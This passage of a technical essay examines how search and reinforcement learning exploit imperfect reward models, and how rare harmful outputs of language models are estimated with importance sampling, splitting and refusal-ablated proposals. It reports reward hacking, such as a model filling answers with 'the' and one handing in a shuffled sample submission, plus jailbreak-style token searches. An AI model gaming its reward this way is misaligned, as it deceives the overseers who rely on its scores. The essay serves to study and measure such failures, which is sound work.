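m_i ← m_i + 0.01 · (U − current average score) · (z_i − m_i)

Each trial moves the means towards the values just tried if the score was above average, and away from them if it was below. The average score rises by about 0.01 per trial, so it reaches 10 after about 1,000 trials. Chance also moves the means in directions that don't affect the score, which adds about 20 nats of divergence to the 50 needed to reach that average. This waste may partly explain why reinforcement learning used more divergence than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

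A best-of-n search starts over with each question, but a trained model keeps the progress made in training. After those 1,000 trials, a single draw scores about 10, and an observer who counted only the candidates compared at that point would record n = 1. A planner that considers three plans before acting may have learned to produce them from millions of scored trials, so the number of plans it considers is a poor measure of how much search went into them.

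Training can also make a rare exploit common. Suppose an exploit starts as one output in 10,000, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1. After 100 updates it makes up 58% of outputs. In best-of-n, each new draw would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the exploit.

Kwa and colleagues produced this deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward that combined an ordinary reward model, which stood for true value, with a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion, even though the training adjusted a KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

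If each token of a 256-token answer had an independent 5% chance of being "the", sampling would produce an answer that was at least half "the" less than once in 10^92 tries. Training produced such an answer because every extra "the" earned a little more reward. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

### A very improbable text with a modest reward

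An adaptive search can travel far from the base distribution without finding a very high score. Kwa and colleagues also ran a search called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with no deliberately planted exploit. The search is a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. It uses the score's gradient to suggest replacement tokens at each position, then tests the suggestions.

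After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence of 133 tokens had a log-probability of −1,339.7 nats under the base model, Llama 2 7B-chat. That is a probability of about 10^(−582), far too low for independent sampling to find the sequence. But its reward was only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model.

The tiny probability is also less impressive than it looks, because a program can reach 10^(−582) by picking tokens at random. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 133 tokens picked uniformly at random have an average log-probability of −1,380 nats or lower under any model with that vocabulary. The comparison with best-of-n depends on how often the base model produces any text with a reward of at least 2.24, which can be vastly more often than it produces one particular text.

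Kwa and colleagues consider a model that outputs the discovered text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its divergence from the base model is about 13.35 nats, and its average reward is 0.019 higher. (The paper prints a gain of 0.0257, but the rewards it reports give 0.019.) A best-of-n search with the same divergence would compare about 1.7 million candidates and, if rewards are normally distributed, gain about five standard deviations.

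So this search reached an extraordinary probability but not an extraordinary reward, though a stronger one might do better.

### Exploits without partial credit, and noisy scores

An adaptive search needs a score that improves along the way. If a lock with a six-digit code shows how many digits are correct, a thief can change one digit at a time and open it in fewer than 60 tries. If the lock shows only success or failure, the thief needs about 500,000 tries on average, and remembering the failures only prevents repeats. Similarly, an exploit that raises the score only once it is complete is as hard for hill climbing to find as for independent sampling, so the bounded-search objection still applies to it in full.

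Partial credit may also lead to a different exploit. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on difficult machine-learning tasks soon settled at a very low reward. In one typical case, the model randomly shuffled the task's sample submission and handed it in. This earned more than a failed attempt at the real task, so training could reinforce it, but it did not lead toward a high score.

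Noise can nearly stop a search that takes small steps. In the hill-climbing example, redrawing a coordinate typically changes the score by about 0.07. If each scoring adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, the program picks the better version only 52% of the time, even when it rescores both. One pass then gains about 0.6 instead of 11.3. Under the same noise, the top scorer among a million independent candidates still gains 3.4, because those candidates differ by much more than 0.07.

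A lucky score can also mislead the later steps of a search that never rechecks it, which is a form of the optimizer's curse. Hill Sampling keeps the recorded score of its best program without running that program again, so if scores are noisy, it could reject a better edit because the current best program got a lucky score.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence. It tuned the twelve parameters of a reward for training agents, using both CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and random search with an equal budget. When it rescored the finalists, the scores of all the CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all the random-search finalists rose. Only the fall fits the optimizer's curse, and the paper labels the pattern a post hoc finding.

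Scoring the same candidate many times removes noise only if the errors change from one scoring to the next. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by the same language model were worth between one and two independent ratings, so most of the error was the same each time. Stable errors don't stall a search the way changing errors do, because a candidate that gains from one keeps its advantage when it is scored again. If partly exploiting such an error earns part of the gain, the search can increase the score step by step.

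### Independent and adaptive search on real tasks

In practice, the advantage of adaptive search is often much smaller than in the 400-coordinate example. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five programming and mathematics tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the prompt included earlier programs. When both approaches had the same number of tokens and the researchers had removed the exploits they found, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

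The other three comparisons involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution beat independent sampling by 23 to 28% on these. Oved and colleagues attribute this to the problem allowing a long series of improvements, so that editing a good program keeps producing better ones. All the margins are probably underestimates, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and independent sampling had nearly stopped.

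Beck and colleagues compared search methods using the same number of model responses for each. Hill Sampling beat independent sampling at packing 26 circles into a square, but the methods performed about equally on a problem about sums and differences of sets. Updating the language model's parameters during the search raised the average score on circle packing but lowered the best one. Training can therefore make good outputs more common while making the best output harder to find.

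Those experiments scored programs by running them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used learned scores instead. They compared an adaptive method, beam search (a form of tree search), with independent sampling of complete solutions. At each step of the beam search, a language model wrote eight continuations of every surviving partial solution, a learned verifier scored them all, and only the best continued.

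Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is correct. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, beam search with a verifier that judged each step led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points in coverage when each method produced one solution. Beam search was behind when each produced 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, with a verifier that predicted the final outcome, beam search fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

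When a search failed, it was usually because the verifier ranked every promising path too low and the search discarded them all. With the outcome verifier, such mistakes accounted for 77 to 89% of failed searches. Beam search performed worse even though it generated roughly eight continuations for each one it kept, so comparing the methods at equal compute would probably make it look worse still.

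Yu and colleagues did not compare verifier scores, so this result doesn't show that beam search reached lower ones. A search can find solutions that the verifier scores highly and still discard the correct ones. Coverage also overstates how well independent sampling would work in practice, because a real system would still have to pick out the correct solution from the 32.

In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiments, the worst gaps between visible and hidden test results often grew as the agents took more steps. No search strategy was best for every agent. Tree search gave the best hidden results with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode.

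### Near-duplicates and the effective number of candidates

Counting candidates can also overstate a search. If a model settles on one approach and writes 100 variations of it, the variations share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use a standard formula from survey statistics for the effective number of samples:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

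Here ρ is the correlation between any two samples. When ρ = 0.5, a million samples estimate an average only about as precisely as two independent ones would. The formula does not apply to best-of-n, which depends on the maximum rather than the average.

For the maximum, suppose every score is the sum of a shared part S and an individual part Z_i, all independent standard normals:

U_i = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

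The shared part raises or lowers all the candidates together, so only the individual parts affect which one scores highest. The highest score averages √(1 − ρ) times the average maximum of n independent draws. With ρ = 0.5 and a million candidates, this average is 3.4, the same as for about 2,000 independent candidates. With ρ = 0.1, a million candidates are equivalent to about 300,000 independent ones. The effective number for a maximum is very roughly n^(1−ρ), so correlation reduces the effective number of candidates much less than the survey formula suggests.

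Separate draws from one model with the same prompt are independent, but they can still repeat each other. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1 billion parameters. The effective number of different answers, based on how often each occurred, was typically only about 13 per problem. A scorer therefore had far fewer than 256 real alternatives to choose from, although written solutions with the same final answer could still differ.

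Repetition among the other answers doesn't change the chance of drawing an exploit, which depends only on n and the exploit's probability in a single draw.

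## Finding and estimating one-in-a-billion failures

Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure p, the probability that a single draw is an exploit, when p is very small. If a developer tests 10,000 outputs and none fails, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a search of a million candidates would contain about 300 failures. To lower the upper limit on p to one in a billion, the developer would have to test three billion outputs without a failure.

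Rare-event simulation needs far fewer samples because it concentrates them near the failures and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Its two main branches, importance sampling and splitting, date from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015).

### Importance sampling

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. In importance sampling, the tester draws from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. Each failure then counts with a weight that undoes the change. If p(x) is the original density and q(x) is the proposal's, the estimate from N draws is

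(1/N) · Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the draws that fail

A good proposal here is a normal distribution centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of its draws are failures. The weight of a draw at x is e^(18 − 6x), which is 1.5 × 10^(−8) at x = 6 and smaller beyond it. With 1,000 draws, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability) is about 8%. Naive sampling, which draws from the original distribution and counts failures, would need about 150 billion draws to reach the same relative error.

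The method can give a wrong estimate without warning. Suppose the system also fails below −6, which doubles the true probability. A proposal centred at 6 produces a draw below −6 less than once in 10^32 times, so in practice the estimate settles at half the true value. The weights look as well behaved as before, and the error estimated from them is still 8%. Drawing half the samples from around −6 would solve the problem, but a tester would do that only if they suspected failures there.

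Even a proposal that covers every failure can be useless if a few draws carry almost all the weight. In the earlier example with 400 coordinates, shifting every coordinate by 0.3 centres the score at 6 and works as well as the proposal above. Suppose it also moves half the coordinates up by 0.15 and the other half down by 0.15, which leaves the score unchanged. Reducing the error to 8% then takes about 9 million draws instead of 1,000. If the extra shifts are about 0.22, the proposal is no better than naive sampling. Language models are prone to this problem because the weight of a text is a product of one probability ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply.

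### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it would have the same weight, equal to the probability the tester wants to know, so a single draw would be enough. Constructing it requires already knowing that probability, but the cross-entropy method, a form of adaptive importance sampling, approaches it by using each round of draws to improve the proposal for the next.

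The tester first chooses a family of proposal distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. In each round, the tester draws 1,000 samples from the current proposal, keeps the highest-scoring 10%, and weights them to correct for drawing from the proposal instead of the original distribution. The tester then picks the member of the family that gives the weighted samples the highest average log-probability. This choice minimizes the KL divergence from the original distribution, restricted to scores above the round's threshold, to the new proposal.

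In the normal example, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.75, 3.3, 4.8 and 6.2 over four rounds. In the fourth round, more than 10% of the draws exceed 6, so the tester uses all of those. A fifth round of 1,000 draws then gives an estimate with an error of about 8%.

The method follows whichever route first leads to high scores, so it is likely to miss failures elsewhere. If the system fails when x is above 6 or below −6, and the score is x, the proposal moves towards 6 and never moves back towards −6. The family of distributions also has to contain a good proposal. A single normal distribution, for example, can't cover both kinds of failure without placing most of its draws elsewhere.

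### Multilevel splitting

In multilevel splitting, every draw comes from the original distribution, but the tester breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. For the normal example, the stages are the 1-in-10 level, the 1-in-100 level and so on: 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, up to 6.00 at the ninth stage. A draw that has passed one stage has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the next.

The tester draws 1,000 values, of which about 100 exceed 1.28, and copies those until there are 1,000 again. To vary the copies, the tester can replace each value z with 0.8z + 0.6ε, where ε is a fresh standard normal draw, and keep the new value only if it is still above 1.28. Repeating this step spreads the copies over the part of the original distribution above 1.28. About 100 of them exceed 2.33, and the tester continues in the same way. The estimate is the product of the nine observed fractions.

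If the draws within each stage are independent, the squared relative error is close to the sum of one term per stage:

9 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.081

This is a relative error of about 28%. In practice it is somewhat larger, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other.

| Method | Draws | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 12 billion | 28% |
| Splitting, nine stages | 9,000 | 28% |
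| Naive sampling | 150 billion | 8% |
| Cross-entropy, five rounds | 5,000 | 8% |
| Importance sampling, centred at 6 | 1,000 | 8% |

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of stages, the error is smallest when a draw is equally likely to pass each one. Badly chosen stages can ruin the estimate. Suppose the tester merges four of the nine stages into one, which a draw passes with probability 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 draws, no draw passes in about 90% of runs, and the estimate is zero. In most of the remaining runs, one draw passes, which makes the stage look ten times as likely as it is. The estimates average out to the right value even though hardly any of them is close to it.

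Adaptive versions choose the stages during the run. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study one that repeatedly replaces the k lowest of n samples with higher-scoring ones. They prove that its estimate is unbiased for every k if the replacements are exact draws from the right distribution. For large samples, adaptive stages can be as accurate as the best fixed ones, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

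No choice of stages helps splitting if nothing distinguishes a draw that is halfway to failure from one that is not. A six-digit lock that shows only whether the whole code is correct has no intermediate stages, so splitting opens it no faster than guessing.

### Finding, estimating and extrapolating

A tester may want an example of a failure, its probability, or a prediction about failures too rare to appear in the test. A method that provides one of these may not provide the others.

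Searching with hill climbing or gradients can find a failure without showing how likely it is. In an extreme case, Kwa and colleagues found a text with probability 10^(−582), which no amount of ordinary use would produce. Failing to find a failure doesn't prove that there are none, either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give both reasons for not relying on optimization alone to assess a model's deployment risk.

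A tester can also estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible. But a tester who treats the bits as random can estimate the probability of that particular output at about 2^(−256) without running the model.

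*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained to write simple children's stories, produced text that was very hard to read, and examined examples of that text. The sampler cut a story at a random point, regenerated the rest, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured higher reading-difficulty scores. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, it found texts orders of magnitude too rare to expect among those stories. Many consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model still gave some of them a high probability for their length. The estimates for the rarest texts are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude, because doubling the run length changed some of them by nearly 100%.

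Extrapolation means fitting a curve to events common enough to measure and extending it to rarer ones. It takes little compute, but it depends on the tail keeping its shape, and the tail of the earlier mixture of normal and Pareto scores changed shape.

### Small transformers with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested estimates against probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities, and selected up to 256 tokens per kind with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to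 come up even once under naive sampling.

One of their importance-sampling methods changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. The first method did better on the one-layer model, and the second did better on the four-layer model.

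Another method extrapolates from the model's internal activations. It splits each of the 65,000 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The method doesn't require finding any input that triggers the event, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which is not quite true. Additional samples did not remove the resulting error.

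For the four-layer model, the random walk's estimates of the probability were typically off by a factor of about 5, the activation method's by about 9, and a constant guess, which stands in for naive sampling, by about 14. The mean squared errors in the natural logarithm of the probability were 2.8, 5.0 and 7.0. The random walk's typical error ranged from a factor of about 3 to about 10, depending on the kind of input. So 65,000 runs can give useful information about a one-in-a-billion event, though much less precisely than in the normal example. The single-token event is much simpler than the failures that worry developers, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge.

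### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

For a full-sized model, a natural proposal is a version of the same model with weaker safeguards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing why such a method is needed. It tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

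Their proposal adds or removes a direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal. Three settings determine how strong this change is, how far to blend the altered model with the original, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests. A stronger change produced more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the original model, which made the importance weights more variable.

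The estimates matched those from naive sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^(−4). The check is only rough at that probability, because the reference estimates came from 10,000 samples, which would contain one failure on average. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates that could not be checked against a reference. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^(−12), but a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 × 10^(−3). If these estimates are even roughly right, a tiny failure probability for one wording is weak evidence that failures will be rare for another.

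In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used splitting instead. Their program writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, with weights that preserve the group's total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but its precision depends heavily on that choice.

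In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10^(−5), and each run used 14,336 samples. When the program grouped stories at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero, whereas about 84% would with naive sampling. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was also worse than naive sampling, because the start of a story reveals little about how it will end. The best groupings used the model's internal activations early on and toxicity later, and were about as accurate as naive sampling with twice as many samples. Even then, the standard deviation of a single run was larger than the probability it was estimating. Averages over all runs came within 1 to 4% of the reference value, but that value has an error of about 28% because it is based on only 13 toxic stories.

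A second test produced a real case of a missed failure mode. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the true probability from about 4 × 10^(−5) to 3 × 10^(−4). Two methods with proposals tuned to the old definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, then gave estimates about 60% too low. The splitting estimates were within 15% of the true value, because their samples had come from the original model and included failures nobody had been looking for.

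### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues use a sample of requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request will be in a much larger set. Each request has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer, which they convert into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that the tail of the scores has the Gumbel form, so the logarithm of the fraction of requests above a high score falls linearly with that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer, higher scores. This implies that −ln p for the 1-in-n request follows a power law in n.

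For example, suppose the 1-in-100 request has a probability of 10^(−8) and the 1-in-1,000 request has 10^(−4). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the forecast is 1% for the 1-in-10,000 request and 10% for the 1-in-100,000 request. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

In a test on requests for dangerous information, the Gumbel method used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts differed from the measured results by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal fit to all the sampled requests. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. The log-normal fit does worse because most of its information comes from ordinary requests.

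The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so its forecasts don't apply to an attacker who adapts.

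In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) extrapolate across blends of two models instead of across requests. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. For example, if blends that are 70%, 80% and 90% original comply with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

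The method matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, but on a limited task. From requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, it had to pick out those with at least one success in 100,000 attempts. This tests whether the method ranks requests correctly, which it could do even if its probabilities were all ten times too high. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the unrestricted model itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The straight line is an empirical pattern in one small model, and no theory shows that it continues to one in a billion.

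### What a guide is worth

The reduction in runs on full-sized models, a factor of about 10 to 30, is far smaller than the factor of 150 million in the normal example. Even a thirtyfold reduction would leave tens of millions of runs for each one-in-a-billion failure found. The factor may well grow as failures become rarer, but among these studies only Wu and Hilton checked estimates against known probabilities that low.

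The main difference is the guide, which is the information a method uses to locate failures or to recognize samples that are getting close to one. In the normal example the guide was perfect, because the tester knew that failures begin at 6. With a guide that good, a few thousand draws are enough to find a one-in-a-billion failure, instead of the billions needed without a guide. A poor guide can be worse than none, as it was for the randomly grouped stories.

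The same is true of a system that searches for high scores. A measured failure rate of one in a billion is reassuring for best-of-n with a thousand candidates, which would include such a failure about once in a million searches, though a system that makes enough decisions will eventually meet one. The same rate is not reassuring for an adaptive search if the score rises steadily on the way to the failure, because the search can follow the rising score there.

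## Measuring the tails of reward models on real outputs

The earlier worked examples started from a known distribution. A developer with a real reward model has only a sample of scores and, for some tasks, a record of which answers were correct. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 used such samples to find out when a larger search leads to worse answers. The two that examined the shape of the scores found little sign of heavy tails. The two with labelled answers give very different impressions of how often the problem occurs.

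### Tools for reading a tail

The section on ceilings applied the Hill estimator to the gaps below a maximum score. Applied to the scores themselves, it measures how heavy a power-law tail is. With U_(1) as the highest score, U_(2) as the second highest and so on, it compares the scores above a chosen cut-off, the top K, with the next one:

h = (1/K) · Σ ln(U_(i) / U_(K+1)), summed over i = 1 to K

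The average natural logarithm of the ratios of the top scores to the next-highest score is h. If the tail function falls like x^(−a), h is about 1/a, so 1/h estimates the tail index a. For example, if the top three scores are 40, 25 and 20 and the next is 16, h is about 0.53 and the estimated index is 1.9.

The estimate h depends heavily on the cut-off K. Its standard error is roughly h/√K, so a small K makes it noisy, but a large K includes scores too low to follow the power law. For a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose true index is 3, the top 1% of a very large sample gives an estimate of about 2.8 and the top 10% gives about 2.1. Analysts therefore usually plot h against K and look for a flat stretch.

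The estimator also returns a number even when the tail doesn't follow a power law. The top 1% of standard normal scores gives h = 0.13, which looks like a heavy tail with an index of about 8. The top 0.1% gives an index of about 12, and the index keeps rising as the cut-off moves outwards, which a single cut-off would not show.

The estimate also depends on the scale's zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers learns only differences in score, so its zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every one of those normal scores changes no ranking, but it raises h from 0.13 to 0.62. That implies an index of 1.6, which would mean the distribution has infinite variance.

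A quantile plot plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. If the reference fits, the points form a straight line. An upward curve on a normal plot shows a tail heavier than the normal's, but even exponential scores, which are light-tailed, produce this curve. An exponential plot is a better test, because a heavy tail makes its slope grow without limit. However, its last few points are unreliable. With exponential scores of mean 1, the gap between the two highest scores exceeds 3 in 5% of samples, regardless of sample size.

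A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the fraction of scores above x, plotted against x. Exponential scores give a straight line, normal scores give a curve that steepens, and Pareto scores give a curve that flattens. With 10,000 scores, only ten determine the plot beyond the 1-in-1,000 level.

Pooling scores from different prompts can make all three tools indicate a heavy tail even when no single prompt has one. Suppose scores are normal for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the prompts and 3 for the rest. In the pooled sample, scores more than three standard deviations above the mean are nearly five times as common as in a normal distribution. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so this excess does not affect the search.

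### Why the tail of the error needs labels

These tools describe the score U, whereas the earlier theorems depend on the error X = U − V. A heavy-tailed score may come from a heavy-tailed true value, in which case selection can work very well. Errors can also be heavy-tailed when the score is light-tailed, as in the earlier example where harm grew exponentially without affecting the score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that value and error could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed, though they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

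On tasks with checkable answers, each answer can be labeled V = 1 if correct and V = 0 if incorrect, so an incorrect answer's score equals its error. Gui and colleagues suggest identifying the error's tail from a log-survival plot of the incorrect answers' scores, which shows the tail directly if errors are independent of correctness.

If errors do depend on correctness, the developer has to compare both groups. Let p_1(s) and p_0(s) be the densities of the score s among correct and incorrect answers. Bayes' rule gives

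odds of being correct at score s = overall odds × p_1(s) / p_0(s)

Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and at some high score the probability density is twice as high for incorrect answers as for correct ones. An answer with that score is then correct 18% of the time. The pooled distribution of scores doesn't determine the ratio of the two densities, so two reward models with identical score histograms can differ greatly in how often their top-scoring answers are correct.

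### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models match human preferences. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that a Llama chatbot wrote starting from five random tokens.

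The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts, where the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill plot did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with an outlier on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range. That value would mean a heavy tail with an index of 5, but normal scores can produce a similar one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chatbot's texts because a chatbot is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens.

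They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, and that this suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The sample of chatbot texts reaches only about the 1-in-16,000 level and has no labels. The token search described earlier went much further from the base distribution but found only a modest reward.

### Letting the tail choose the selection rule

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu and colleagues estimate the tail of the scores for each prompt and use the estimate to set how strongly to favour high scores. Their measure, κ, describes how closely the scores cluster near the maximum of 1.

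Their method moves between two existing rules, each of which gives a candidate with score r a weight:

- The optimistic rule uses e^(r/λ), which is the best weighting when the penalty for leaving the base distribution is λ times the KL divergence. Best-of-n is its limit as λ approaches zero.
- The pessimistic rule uses r/λ, with negative values set to zero. It comes from a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more severely.

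With λ = 0.1, the optimistic rule makes a candidate with a score of 1 about 148 times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.5. The pessimistic rule makes it only twice as likely. A family of penalties called Tsallis divergences gives rules between these two. Best-of-Tails uses a rule closer to the optimistic one when κ is small and closer to the pessimistic one when κ is large.

Part of the reason is that selection has little to gain when many answers already score near the maximum. Under their model of the tail, the average score is κ/(1 + κ). If κ = 10, a random answer averages 0.91, so selection can add at most 0.09, and a small error in the scores can cancel that gain. If κ = 1/2, the average is 0.33 and selection can add up to 0.67.

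Hsu and colleagues report that the adaptive rule did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, with several combinations of language model and reward model. The rule needs no labels. But κ depends only on the scores, so two prompts with the same scores would have the same κ even if the top answers were right for one and wrong for the other.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

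Two preprints from October 2026 add the missing labels. Yano and colleagues used the data from *Large Language Monkeys*, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. The researchers scored the answers with six of the top-ranked reward models on a newer version of RewardBench.

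Summary figures for three of the datasets cover 18 combinations of dataset and reward model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Among individual cases, 71% showed both features. If scores are normal, these two features together produce the reward-hacking pattern from the section on dependent errors, in which accuracy rises and eventually falls towards zero.

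The crossover can come early or far beyond any feasible search. Applying the earlier formula to the summary figures gives n* = 22 for one reward model on grade-school mathematics. For another, on competition problems answered by Pythia 12B, it gives about 10^331 because the two variances are nearly equal, at 19 and 20. These calculations are crude because they use averages over many problems, but they show that we can learn little about feasible searches by counting how often incorrect answers have the wider spread.

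Variance also includes spread on both sides of the distribution, but search selects only high-scoring answers. On grade-school mathematics, incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models, so some of their extra spread is harmless. The results are more worrying for competition problems answered by Pythia, where incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail on the high side for four of the six reward models.

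The normal distribution was often a poor fit, particularly for incorrect answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it passed a goodness-of-fit test in 41% of cases for correct answers and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed normal distribution raised these rates to 56% and 41%, while a Student-t distribution, which allows heavier tails, raised them only to 42% and 9.4%. This agrees with the 2024 finding of light tails, although the test measures fit across the whole distribution and so gives only weak evidence about its extremes.

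Average accuracy kept rising in large searches all the same. The table shows the smallest Skywork reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Candidates | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy where reward hacking occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| 256 | 35.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,024 | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| 8,192 | 37.3% | 3.7% |

The other three reward models with published figures show the same two trends. The last column includes only cases where hacking occurred, so it shows how far accuracy can fall but not how often it does. The bottom row also depends heavily on single answers. A search that draws 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 returns the pool's top scorer more than half the time, so if that answer is wrong, the search usually gets the problem wrong.

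The stopping rule described earlier reduced this damage. In the hacking cases, it raised accuracy at 8,192 candidates from 3.7% to 7.9%. Over all problems, it left accuracy at 37.3% while using 28% fewer candidates.

### Thirty-two answers per prompt

Gui and colleagues tested more reward models on much smaller pools. They used public data in which four language models had written 32 answers to each prompt. The data covered five tasks, with about 500 prompts each: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

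For each pair, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers with the share among all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, which used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the second candidate onwards, by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. One of these models had 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the decline.

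Another of the three was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores had looked light-tailed in 2024. Out of 32 of these programs, the one Starling scored highest was correct 16.5 points less often than a random pick. The results don't conflict, because the 2024 sample contained a different kind of text, but they show that the shape of the score distribution is a poor guide to whether the top-scoring outputs are good.

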